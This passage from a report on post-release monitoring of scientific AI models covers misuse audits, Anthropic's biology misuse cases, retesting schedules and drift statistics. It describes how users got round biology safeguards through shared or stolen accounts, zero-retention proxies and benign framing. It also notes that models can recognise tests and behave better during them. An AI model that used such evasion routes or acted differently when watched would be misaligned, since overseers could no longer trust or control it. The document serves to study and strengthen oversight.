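The 95% detection rate is also hard to verify. Planting test sessions is far more efficient than reading a random sample of unflagged sessions to see what the classifier missed. By the rule of three, finding no misuse in 3,000 unflagged sessions shows only that the share of missed cases is below about 1 in 1,000, which would allow up to 1,000 missed cases in a million sessions. If testers instead plant 100 sessions and the audit catches 95, the detection rate for sessions of that kind is probably between 89% and 98%, though real misuse may look different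 from what the testers imagined.

### Counting flags by account

Reviewers can save a lot of work by looking at accounts instead of sessions. Suppose the million sessions come from 5,000 accounts with 200 sessions each, and the 20 sessions of concern come from two of them, ten from each.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, an ordinary account gets one flag on average, while each of the two accounts of concern gets about ten. If reviewers examine only accounts with at least six flags, they will almost certainly examine both, along with about three ordinary accounts that reached six by chance. That gives them about five accounts to examine instead of 5,000 flags. The gain is smaller at a false-alarm rate of 5%, because ordinary accounts average ten flags and the two accounts of concern average 19.

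| False-alarm rate | False flags | Flags needed before reviewers open an account | Ordinary accounts they open | Chance that they open a given account of concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 6 | About 3 | Over 99% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 16 | About 220 | 88% |

Even at 5%, examining 220 accounts is feasible, though reviewing an account takes longer than reviewing a single session. Reading an account's sessions together can also reveal a project that the user has spread over many conversations, none of which looks alarming alone.

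The calculation assumes that false flags are spread evenly across accounts, but they won't be. A laboratory that works on dangerous viruses might get 60 flags in 200 sessions and come top of the list every month. Comparing each account with its own history and stated purpose makes more sense. Eight flags in a month for a crop-science institute that has never had one are probably more interesting than the virus laboratory's usual 60. Trusted access helps because the developer has a record of what each customer said it would do.

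The calculation also treats each account as one person. When many unrelated people share an account, their combined flags can make it stand out even if no one person's would. Someone who spread those 20 sessions over 20 accounts would add only one flag to each, and none would stand out. Developers therefore also group accounts by organisation and by other signs that they belong together.

### Expert review and action

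A specialist who reviews an account has to judge how dangerous the activity is and whether it fits the user's purpose. OpenAI includes both judgments in its process and accepts that some legitimate research will need this kind of review. One answer is rarely enough to judge by, so the reviewer may also need the rest of the account's history, the customer's application and perhaps the customer's published papers. Asking the customer is often the quickest way to settle a doubt, but it also warns anyone with something to hide.

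If doubt remains, OpenAI can monitor the customer more closely, ask for information, narrow its access, require it to fix security problems or revoke access altogether. Some responses can be automatic. According to the newsletter Last Week in AI (2026), Anthropic redirects flagged biology requests from its model Claude Opus 5.5 to Opus 5. If the flag is false, this disrupts an honest scientist's work only a little, whereas wrongly revoking an account could stop a drug project halfway through. Because so many flags are false, mild and reversible responses make sense until a specialist has reviewed the case.

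### Summaries in place of transcripts

Every false flag that a reviewer opens exposes an honest scientist's unpublished work to a stranger. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a tool that lets Anthropic study how people use Claude without reading their conversations. The programmer Willison (2024) explains that Claude summarises the conversations, groups them into clusters and analyses the clusters, so private details should be gone before anyone sees the results. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* adds that the system keeps only general patterns and leaves out private or sensitive details.

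According to the paper's list of safety uses, reproduced on the website Empirical Economics of AI, Anthropic has used Clio to find coordinated abuse, watch for unexpected problems when it launches new capabilities and improve its other monitoring. Improving other monitoring may be the most useful of these for a scientific model. *What LLM Users Want* reports that Clio found clusters of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifier had wrongly flagged and others that it had wrongly let through. If a biology model's classifier flagged a third of all sessions about vaccine purification, a summary like Clio's would show it, and fixing that fault might remove thousands of false flags.

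Summaries are much worse at finding a rare misuser, because a tool that keeps only general patterns will tend to miss 20 sessions in a million. Summaries also protect privacy less well when a model has few customers. A cluster about one type of cancer drug could contain thousands of people's conversations in a general assistant, but might come from a single company in a model that 40 companies use. A rival could then learn from the cluster's title alone what that company is working on.

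### Five cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) presented five cases in which people had used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knows, no other private company had published such evidence about its own service. All five cases involved users in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries.

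| Case | How it came to light | What the biology classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Funding application for work that could make a virus more dangerous | A classifier blocked a request; a link to a military institute led staff to investigate further | Blocked the requests |
| Several weeks of planning and analysis for research on another virus | Unstated | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
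| Funding application for research on a family of viruses | Unstated, though technical traces linked the account to others that Anthropic had banned | Let it through |
| Computer design of molecules based on natural toxins, with medical aims | Unstated; Anthropic banned the account for breaking its regional rules | Largely let it through |
| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Unstated; Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its regional rules | Largely let it through |

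The first case is the only one in which a flag clearly led to an investigation. The classifier had already blocked the request, but staff looked further because of the institution involved. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to language models. Much of its traffic went through a service with zero data retention, which hid the content. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that offer zero data retention.

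In the third case, more than a dozen unrelated customers shared one account, and one of them used Claude Opus 5 to draft the whole funding application in about an hour. The classifiers didn't block it because its stated aim was to understand how to weaken a virus. Anthropic points out that the same knowledge would help someone preserve or strengthen the virus.

The classifiers also let most of the toxin work through, as Anthropic had designed them to. They are meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these users were trained scientists working on new molecules with plausible medical uses. In the last case, the researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions of some substances in progress reports vague. The aim may have been to conceal the work, but scientists also have ordinary reasons for being vague about unpublished research.

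Intent is hard to establish even from a whole conversation. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed that their work was basic or defensive. A user can therefore be sincerely mistaken about what a project is for.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. Starting from institutions avoids much of the false-alarm problem, because experts can review roughly 35 projects closely. However, the search covers only institutions that Anthropic already had reason to watch and could connect to an account. Anthropic doesn't state how many of the 35 it found concerning, so the results can't be used to calculate a rate of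 misuse.

Anthropic concludes from these cases that trusted access is "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities". A classifier can't reliably detect an expert's intent, so the developer needs to know the user's identity and employer, and to keep enough data to notice misuse later. Anthropic would also keep filters for the most dangerous content. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has user vetting but no real-time blocking, and neither company has published a comparison of the two approaches.

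The argument about intent is convincing, but the cases are weaker evidence that vetting would keep such users out. The users in these cases had all got past one set of access rules already, and people can steal or borrow an approved organisation's access. In the cybercrime part of the same document, Anthropic describes an attacker who used a stolen access key for about three weeks. The Next Web reports that a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use one of Anthropic's most capable models without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of this access from an outside tip.

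### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm these findings. The company has good reasons to withhold the details, which might expose innocent scientists or teach someone a dangerous technique. But without them, a reader can't tell whether 35 is the right count, whether another expert would have found the same projects worrying, or whether Anthropic picked cases that suited its conclusion. OpenAI's statements about its monitoring can't be confirmed by outsiders either. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or refute. She is writing about the risk of humans losing control of AI, but the criticism applies equally here.

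METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gained a partial view of Anthropic's monitoring in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. They agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards. After they saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, its monitoring looked weaker to them than the public evidence suggested.

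Jurkovic and colleagues' judgement doesn't transfer directly to biology. The monitoring appendix in Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 covers the company's internal use of its models, where monitoring aims to catch misbehaving models rather than misbehaving customers. The review was also fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Still, anyone who had read only the public version would probably have overrated the monitoring, and most people have only the public version of the biology audits.

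More access doesn't necessarily produce more public evidence. METR had a high level of access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing it as confidential information that could help other AI developers. In an assessment of biological misuse, much of the evidence would be dangerous as well as confidential, so even more of it would probably have to stay secret.

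Preparing for an outside check can uncover incidents that a company's own scan missed. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three cases of unauthorised access after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, complained that the company had not fully explained which models and period the scan covered, or whether it could affirm that there were no other incidents. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth case in a set of transcripts the scan had missed.

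For biology audits, a trusted outside body could measure the detection rate without seeing any customer's data. It would open accounts, plant test sessions written by specialists, and publish what share the developer caught and how long that took. OpenAI could commission such a test for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, and the result would fill two of the largest gaps in the system card.

### Whether the same audit finds scientific errors

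An audit for misuse can also show that a model has started answering requests it used to refuse. Suppose a classifier flags 400 requests a week and the model normally refuses 320 of them. If refusals fall to 200 in the week after an update, the update has probably weakened the model's safety training. Auditors can tell this without working out which users meant harm. The test is less informative for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, because OpenAI trained it to answer most questions it might otherwise refuse.

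Wrong answers are much harder to find than misuse. A misuse classifier flags dangerous subjects and suspicious requests, so it would miss a model wrongly saying that two reagents are safe to store together. OpenAI promises to monitor "customer experience", which could include complaints about mistakes, but the four signals it lists are for detecting misuse. To find a scientific error, an auditor needs a record of the true answer to compare with the model's.

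Some of the model's answers can be checked against existing records. For example, a developer could pick 2,000 of the model's hazard classifications at random from the logs and have a program compare them with suppliers' safety data sheets. If 60 are wrong, the error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3% to 3.8%. Unlike a count of user reports, this is a failure rate, and the developer can track it across versions.

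An error rate measured against safety data sheets is probably too low as an estimate for all the compounds people ask about. Compounds with a sheet are likely to be well known, and the model may have seen the sheets in training. The new compounds on which it is most likely to fail have no sheet. For those, an auditor can look for indirect signs of error. The model may give different answers to the same question in different sessions, or change its answer as soon as the user objects, but a model that is consistently wrong will do neither.

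For a new compound, the true answer comes from an experiment, and the result may never appear in the developer's logs. Sometimes it does appear, because users return to ask what went wrong. In one of the weapons cases that Anthropic describes, the users came back to Claude within hours of a field test that appeared to have failed. A developer could search its logs for chemists who return after a failed reaction, and link each reported failure to the model's earlier advice. This would produce examples to investigate but no error rate, since users whose experiments work have less reason to come back.

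Calculating a failure rate requires counts of both successes and failures, which customers could report regularly. Each session could have a code that the scientist copies into the laboratory notebook, so that someone can match the prediction to the result months later. If the model provider retains no data, the customer would have to do the matching.

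## Testing a released model again

Most questions in a usage log have no known right answer, which limits what an audit can find. In periodic re-evaluation, the developer instead tests the model on questions with known answers and on requests it should refuse, then compares the results with those of earlier rounds. The tests can include dangerous requests that honest users would never make.

### Why an unchanged model needs new tests

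Drift can make a model's test results out of date even when the model hasn't changed. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that identified emergency patients at high risk of admission to hospital. It used inputs such as a patient's breathing rate and how they had arrived, and its performance fell when COVID-19 changed both.

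When the correct answers change, the developer has to update the tests. If regulators reclassify a solvent as a carcinogen, for example, a model that still labels it safe would get full marks under the old answer key.

Release tests can also miss abilities the model already had. Anthropic notes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) that output generally improves the longer a model thinks. A biology model tested with short reasoning and no tools may therefore fail at a dangerous task it could complete with better prompts or new software. Developers should repeat tests for hazardous abilities with the best prompts and tools known at the time, even if the model's parameters haven't changed.

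How much to worry about drift depends on the kind of model. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals can't assume a general language model will decay as patients change, because it wasn't trained for one task in one population. Its performance varies instead with prompts, advances in knowledge and the setting where it is used. A model that predicts toxicity from chemical structure is much more like the older hospital algorithms. A language model fine-tuned on chemistry is probably somewhere between the two.

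### Schedules and triggers

A developer can test a released model on a schedule, or whenever something relevant happens. Scheduled tests can find faults that nobody suspects, but they may find them late. If tests run every 13 weeks, a fault that starts at a random time will be present for an average of six and a half weeks before the next test. Event-triggered tests can happen sooner, but only if the people responsible know about the event. Kellogg and colleagues point out that a hospital may not know when a vendor has updated a language model, and a university group that builds on a hosted base model could be in the same position.

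A sensible compromise is a small test every week and a full one after any of these events.

| Event | Why earlier results may no longer hold | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| New base model or more fine-tuning | Accuracy and refusals can both change | The full set, including harmful requests spread over several turns |
| New tool or standing instruction | The combination may fail even if each part works | The same tasks with and without the change |
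| New hardware or a compressed version | The same model may give different answers | The same questions on both systems |
| New field or type of user | Their questions may differ from the test questions | Fresh questions from the new field |
| Correction in the science | The answer key is out of date | The corrected questions |
| Better prompting method | It may bring out abilities that earlier tests missed | Hazardous abilities |
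| Cluster of reports, or a fault in a related model | The fault may be wider than the reports suggest | The reported cases and close variants |

The organisation that uses the model has to do some of this work. The MHRA's *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies (real-world monitoring)*, guidance from the UK medicines regulator, makes hospitals and other adopters responsible for assessing the effect of a developer's updates.

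*Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) proposes a stricter schedule. If nobody can monitor the performance of a changing health AI system, regulators could license it for only a short period, after which it would have to pass its tests again. Under such a "sunset" clause, a model goes out of use if nobody retests it, so these clauses would suit models whose makers have moved on to other work. The paper also calls for a plan to remove a system safely if it starts to fail or loses its technical support.

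### Keeping the questions useful

A fixed, private set of questions lets the developer compare rounds of testing fairly, but it becomes less useful over time. The questions may no longer resemble what users ask. They can also leak, either because someone publishes them or because the developer trains a later version on logs that include the test sessions. The score then rises without the model getting better at chemistry.

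Adding fresh questions in each round helps reveal a leak. For example, two successive versions of a model might both score 95% on 1,000 fixed questions, but the newer one might score 86% on 200 fresh ones. Either the fresh questions are harder, or the model has got worse and a leak has hidden the decline. Running the older version on the fresh questions should show which. If it also scores about 86%, the fresh questions are harder. If it scores 95%, the newer version has probably got worse.

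Some language models can recognise when they are being tested, and may behave better then than they do in use. A harmful request is easy to recognise as a test if it has no context or follows the format of a well-known benchmark. Developers can make tests more realistic by adapting real sessions, with confidential details removed, and sending them through the interface that customers use. They can also compare the test results with the usage audit. If a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests in tests but only 70% of similar ones in the logs, the tests overstate how often it refuses such requests in use.

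### How many questions a round needs

A small test set will miss changes that matter. Take a chemistry model that gives a wrong hazard classification 2% of the time, and a developer who wants to know if the rate rises to 4%. The developer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (its "power"). If each round uses a new random sample, the number of questions needed in each is

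n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. This gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

An expert who spends five minutes on each answer would need about 95 hours to grade one round of roughly 1,140 answers. With only 200 questions, a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4% would increase the expected number of failures from four to eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

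Asking the same questions in both rounds reduces the number needed, because the developer can see which answers changed. If 3% of the questions go from right to wrong and 1% go from wrong to right, about 780 questions are enough to detect the two-point drop in accuracy. For rarer failures, there are soon too many questions for humans to grade. Detecting a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 takes about 23,500 questions a round.

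### Control charts for gradual change

A developer who compares each round of tests only with the one before can miss a slow decline, because no single step is large enough to stand out. Factories have long used control charts for this problem. Feng and colleagues recommend them for hospital AI, to distinguish a real change in a system from ordinary variation.

One type is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. Like the sequential test for weekly reports, it adds up evidence over time. If x_t is the number of failures in week t, the running score is

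S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

The score starts at zero. It rises in weeks with more failures than the allowance, k, and falls in weeks with fewer, though never below zero. k is usually about halfway between the normal count and the count that the developer wants to detect. The chart raises an alarm when the score reaches a limit, h.

If the developer of the chemistry model grades 200 answers a week, the normal count is four failures, and a doubled rate would produce eight. That gives k = 6, and h can also be 6. Here are seven weeks in which the model slowly gets worse:

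| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 4 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The alarm comes in week 7. A simpler rule, which raises an alarm when the failures in a single week reach 11, has about the same rate of false alarms but would not have raised an alarm in any of these weeks. The next table compares the average wait for an alarm under the two rules.

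| True failure rate | CUSUM | Each week alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (normal, so the alarm is false) | About 8 years | About 8 years |
| 3% | 12 weeks | 25 weeks |
| 4% | 3.6 weeks | 5.6 weeks |

The advantage is greatest for the smaller rise. But as Feng and colleagues note, a CUSUM assumes that the normal rate is known. A release test with 23 failures in 1,140 questions gives a rate of 2%, but the true rate could be from about 1.3% to 3%. If it were 3%, the chart would raise an alarm after about 12 weeks, even though the rate had not changed.

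### When correct answers are scarce

Grading 200 answers a week is feasible when a chemist can look up the correct answers, but not if each one requires an experiment. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sequence of statistical tests that reserves scarce correct answers for where they are most needed.

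The first tests compare recent inputs with those from before release, which can be done without knowing the correct answers. A change in the inputs gives the developer a reason to pay for some experiments, but it doesn't prove that performance has fallen, since users may have moved on to compounds that the model handles well. Other tests, which do require correct answers, check for a change in how common each answer is or in the relation between inputs and answers.

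The developer then tests performance in two ways. One test looks for a fall of more than a tolerable amount, τ, since release. With M₀ as the score at release and M₁ as the score now, it starts from the assumption that

M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

and rejects it only if the evidence is strong enough. The other test checks whether the current score is below a fixed minimum.

A test for a fall in accuracy and a test against a minimum accuracy can give different results. Suppose a toxicity model was right about 92% of 2,000 compounds at release and is now right about 87% of 500, and the developer tolerates a fall of up to three points. The estimated fall is five points, but the model passes the first test because the 95% range, about 1.8 to 8.2 points, includes falls smaller than three. If the minimum is 90%, the model fails the second test, because a model that met the minimum would score 87% or lower less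 than 2% of the time. The developer should therefore choose the test and the limit before seeing the results.

The first test also keeps the model in use unless the data show a decline. With only 50 new results, even a serious decline would usually go undetected, and a developer could mistake the lack of evidence for a pass. For a dangerous failure, it would be safer to keep the model in use only if the data show that the decline is smaller than τ.

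A model can fail on one group of compounds with little change in its average accuracy. If its accuracy on a class that makes up 5% of its work falls from 90% to 50%, its overall accuracy falls by only two points. Dolin and colleagues therefore also test whether the pattern of right and wrong answers has shifted among different kinds of input. They acknowledge that finding the affected group when few correct answers are available is an unsolved problem.

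When the budget is small, they suggest using early indicators in place of outcomes that take a long time to appear, or checking the cases about which the model is least certain. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes a tool that estimates this uncertainty as software looks for bleeding on brain scans, so that doctors receive a warning while treating the patient. Neither method will find an error that the model makes with confidence, so the developer should also check some answers at random.

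A laboratory's own results can mislead, because chemists rarely make a compound that a model has predicted to be toxic. If the model is wrongly rejecting good compounds, the laboratory is unlikely to find out. It could check by testing a few of the rejected compounds, if that is safe. Feng and colleagues list a similar difficulty in hospitals, where treatment prompted by an AI system can hide the outcome it predicted.

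Dolin and colleagues limit their framework to models that make predictions, such as diagnoses or risk scores. They leave out language models, whose answers vary from run to run and are harder to mark right or wrong. The framework would fit a model that predicts toxicity much better than one that writes laboratory protocols.

### Scores that change for trivial reasons

Language models' safety scores can change a lot without any meaningful change in how a developer made or tested the model. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on ordinary questions and answers. They repeated each training run with five random seeds, which set the random choices made during training. They then tested 150 saved copies of the models on 440 unsafe requests and measured the share each complied with.

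Fine-tuning made the models comply more often, as in many of the medical cases, but the size of the increase varied even between copies trained on the same data with the same settings. In the most extreme case, copies of a model with a billion parameters complied with anywhere from 73% to 82% of the requests. By a standard test, a gap that large on 440 requests would arise by chance less than 1 time in 500. A developer who had changed the training data between two such copies would probably have attributed the gap to that change.

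Scores also varied when the team tested a single copy five times, and they varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Temperature, a setting that controls how random each answer is, caused part of this variation. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 increased average compliance in the Llama models but had no clear effect in the Mistral models.

Two scores aren't enough to show that a model has become less safe. The developer should keep the old version and test both versions several times, with the same settings and judge. To blame the new training data, the developer would also have to train several copies on the old data and several on the new. That may be too expensive for a large model, but it isn't necessary for deciding whether to release a particular copy. If that copy repeatedly complies with 82% of unsafe requests, it is unsafe whatever the cause.

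The share of requests a model complies with also doesn't fully measure harm. In one example from Fraser and colleagues, the scoring program marked two models as complying with the same request, though one reply was essentially harmless and the other highly toxic. They studied small models and general training data, so scores for a large scientific model may vary more or less than theirs.

### Epic's sepsis model

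The best-known case of a hospital retesting a vendor's model involves a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software company Epic released it in 2018 to warn staff which patients are likely to develop sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic's own fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model missed 67% of patients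 with sepsis, according to a summary by NHLBI, a US government health institute.

The lower accuracy doesn't clearly show that the model got worse, because the patients were from 2018 and 2019, soon after its release, and Epic and the researchers had counted different things as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in other outside tests.

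Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can fine-tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version did better than the old one on the same patients at every site, with AUCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version.

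The model still produced many false alarms. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the study, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients or get many more alerts. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to run its own tests.

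By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations were using the corrected version, but more than 100 still used the original. A laboratory that buys a chemistry model should likewise test it on its own compounds, using a definition of failure that matters to its chemists.

### Faults that Anthropic's tests missed

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) explains that the cause was three faults in the systems that run the models. One sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another corrupted some of the output. The third came from a hidden fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips, and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost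 two weeks.

Willison's note *Anthropic* (2025) quotes the company's account that its own evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not sent in as feedback. On its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it find the bugs. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company also admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

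Faults that affect only some requests are hard to detect partly because they change the overall error rate so little. If a fault doubles the error rate from 5% to 10% for 16% of requests, the overall rate rises to just 5.8%, and detecting that rise with 80% power would take about 12,500 questions a round. Running the same questions on each type of server and comparing the results is much more efficient, because the affected servers stand out. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations in more places. InfoQ quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was more struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one piece of code for a particular fault.

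A similar problem occurred in spring 2026, this time in products built on the models, including the programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic had reduced the default amount of reasoning. A bug then made the tool repeatedly discard the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and an instruction to keep answers short made its code worse. At first, neither staff use nor the company's tests reproduced the reported problems. The instruction had passed several weeks of testing, but one of the broader evaluations Anthropic ran after the complaints showed a 3% drop.

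The company has since promised to run broad tests on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions and to have more staff use the same version as the public. Two internal experiments had helped hide the bug from its engineers. Customers who connected to the models directly, without these products, were unaffected. A developer who tests a chemistry model directly could therefore get good results while scientists get bad answers from the software built around it.

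### Monitoring in hospitals

Few makers of medical AI appear to plan for this kind of testing. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found a plan for monitoring after release in only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA. The review was about gaps in reporting, so some makers may have unpublished plans.

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford Health Care's own monitoring system, which tracks three things. "System integrity" covers crashes, errors and unintended effects of changes to other software. "Performance" is whether the AI stays accurate as medical practice changes, and "impact" is whether it still benefits doctors and patients. Each tool has a monitoring plan that specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes and what they should do. The framework covers both predictive and generative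 AI. Keyes and colleagues warn that the work is expensive for hospitals with few resources, and that departments may disagree about what counts as success.

A laboratory's plan could be equally specific. For example, a named chemist could grade 200 of the model's hazard classifications every Monday. If the CUSUM score reached 6, the safety officer would stop people from relying on those classifications the same day.

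Vanderbilt University Medical Center designed its monitoring platform, VAMOS, with the people who would use it. A team held nine design sessions with clinicians, managers and technical experts, then interviewed eight people about a working version (Vanderbilt University, *Human Centered Design of an Artificial Intelligence Monitoring System*, 2025). The study examined which features the system needed, such as performance dashboards, but didn't measure how many failures it would catch.

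Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* describes how staff use the platform to set acceptable limits for measures such as accuracy, drift, fairness and how people respond to alerts. If a model goes outside these limits, staff can investigate, update or pause it. Peter Embi, who leads the project and coined the term algorithmovigilance, calls the software "a 1.0 version". Vanderbilt has made it open source, and Mass General Brigham and the university health systems UCSF and OHSU are listed as members of a group that will share what they learn. If one hospital finds that an algorithm works badly for a group of patients, others using it could check for the same problem before they have enough cases to notice it themselves.

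Monitoring each use separately becomes impractical when one language model does dozens of jobs. Kellogg and colleagues propose monitoring the abilities those jobs share, such as summarising or translating. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses one model to summarise hospital stays, write up doctors' conversations with patients and draft discharge instructions. Each application leaves out information, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. Combining the results shows that the omissions occur when the input is very long, and the hospital can fix all three applications by shortening the input. For routine checks, another language model would screen the answers and people would review those it flagged. Kellogg and colleagues expect very high-risk uses will still need their own monitoring.

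Combining test results from several applications helps when they share a fault, but it can make a fault in only one of them harder to detect. Suppose three chemistry tools run on the same model, each with 380 checked answers a round. If the failure rate rises from 2% to 4% in all three, a test of any one tool has about a 37% chance of detecting the rise, while a test of the combined 1,140 answers has an 80% chance. If the rise affects only one tool, the combined rate goes from 2% to about 2.7%, and the combined test has only about an 18% chance of detecting it, compared with 37% for testing that tool alone.

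## Models whose use the developer cannot see

When scientists run a model on their own machines, the developer has no usage records to audit and may not know who the users are. The developer can keep testing its own copy, but otherwise monitoring depends on what other people notice, including researchers who test popular models and companies that make DNA.

### What the developer loses

A developer cannot see how a model is used when it runs on a customer's own machines or when its weights are open, but in the first case the customer has at least signed a contract.

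| | Hosted by the developer | On a customer's machines | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | The developer has them, unless it has promised not to keep them | The customer has them | Each user has their own, if they keep any |
| List of users | Every account | The customers, though perhaps not their staff | None |
| Updates | Reach everyone at once | The contract can require them | Each user decides |
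| Recall | The developer switches the model off | The contract can require deletion, which is hard to check | Impossible |

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that sites such as Hugging Face can stop many casual misusers by taking a model down. A determined person can still find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. Corrections may also fail to reach copies already downloaded. If a chemistry model's developer fixes a fault in version 2.1, a laboratory that downloaded version 2.0 may go on using it for years, and so may any software built on it.

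Safeguards built into a model don't make up for the developer being unable to see how it is used, because users can remove them. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) gives watermarks and built-in screening as examples of removable safeguards. The paper adds that withholding the weights may achieve little if the developer publishes the code and training data, since a competent user with enough computing power can train an equivalent model.

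### How many biological models there are

The most widely quoted figures come from the *Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe published in 2025. Chan and colleagues report that it identified 1,107 tools in 76 countries. A set of RAND Europe slides, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), puts the total at 1,131, of which 890 came from a literature search, 196 from experts and 45 from a targeted search. The tools fall into eight categories, such as protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of a pathogen's properties.

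The index assessed only 57 of these tools in detail. They were chosen for variety in task and design from 367 that might have frontier capabilities. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 as "Red", the level of highest concern, and 15 as "Amber". The 13 Red tools are the 23% of the highest-performing tools that Bengio and colleagues describe as having high misuse potential, and eight of them (61.5%) were fully open source.

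One tool more or less would change that 61.5% by almost eight points, and neither percentage applies to all 1,107 tools. Availability also counted towards a tool's score in the index, so open tools may have been somewhat more likely to get a high rating. Chan and colleagues report that the index showed no correlation between a tool's accessibility and its capabilities for misuse, which suggests that developers weren't keeping the riskier tools closed.

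The research group Epoch AI found that only 3% of 375 biological models had any safeguard, a figure Bengio and colleagues also quote. The original announcement, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025), gives the figure as "fewer than 3%" of more than 360 models. Villalobos and Atanasov counted filtering of training data, risk evaluations, refusals and access controls as safeguards, and gave priority to recent frontier models.

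Epoch AI's newer count, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. It found documented safeguards for 3.2% of them, or about 38 models, more than half of which were general language models such as GPT-5.2. Excluding general language models, the figure was 1.4%. The newer count includes many more obscure models and treats risk evaluations separately, so its 3.2% can't be compared directly with the earlier 3%. Both counts also depend on what developers chose to document.

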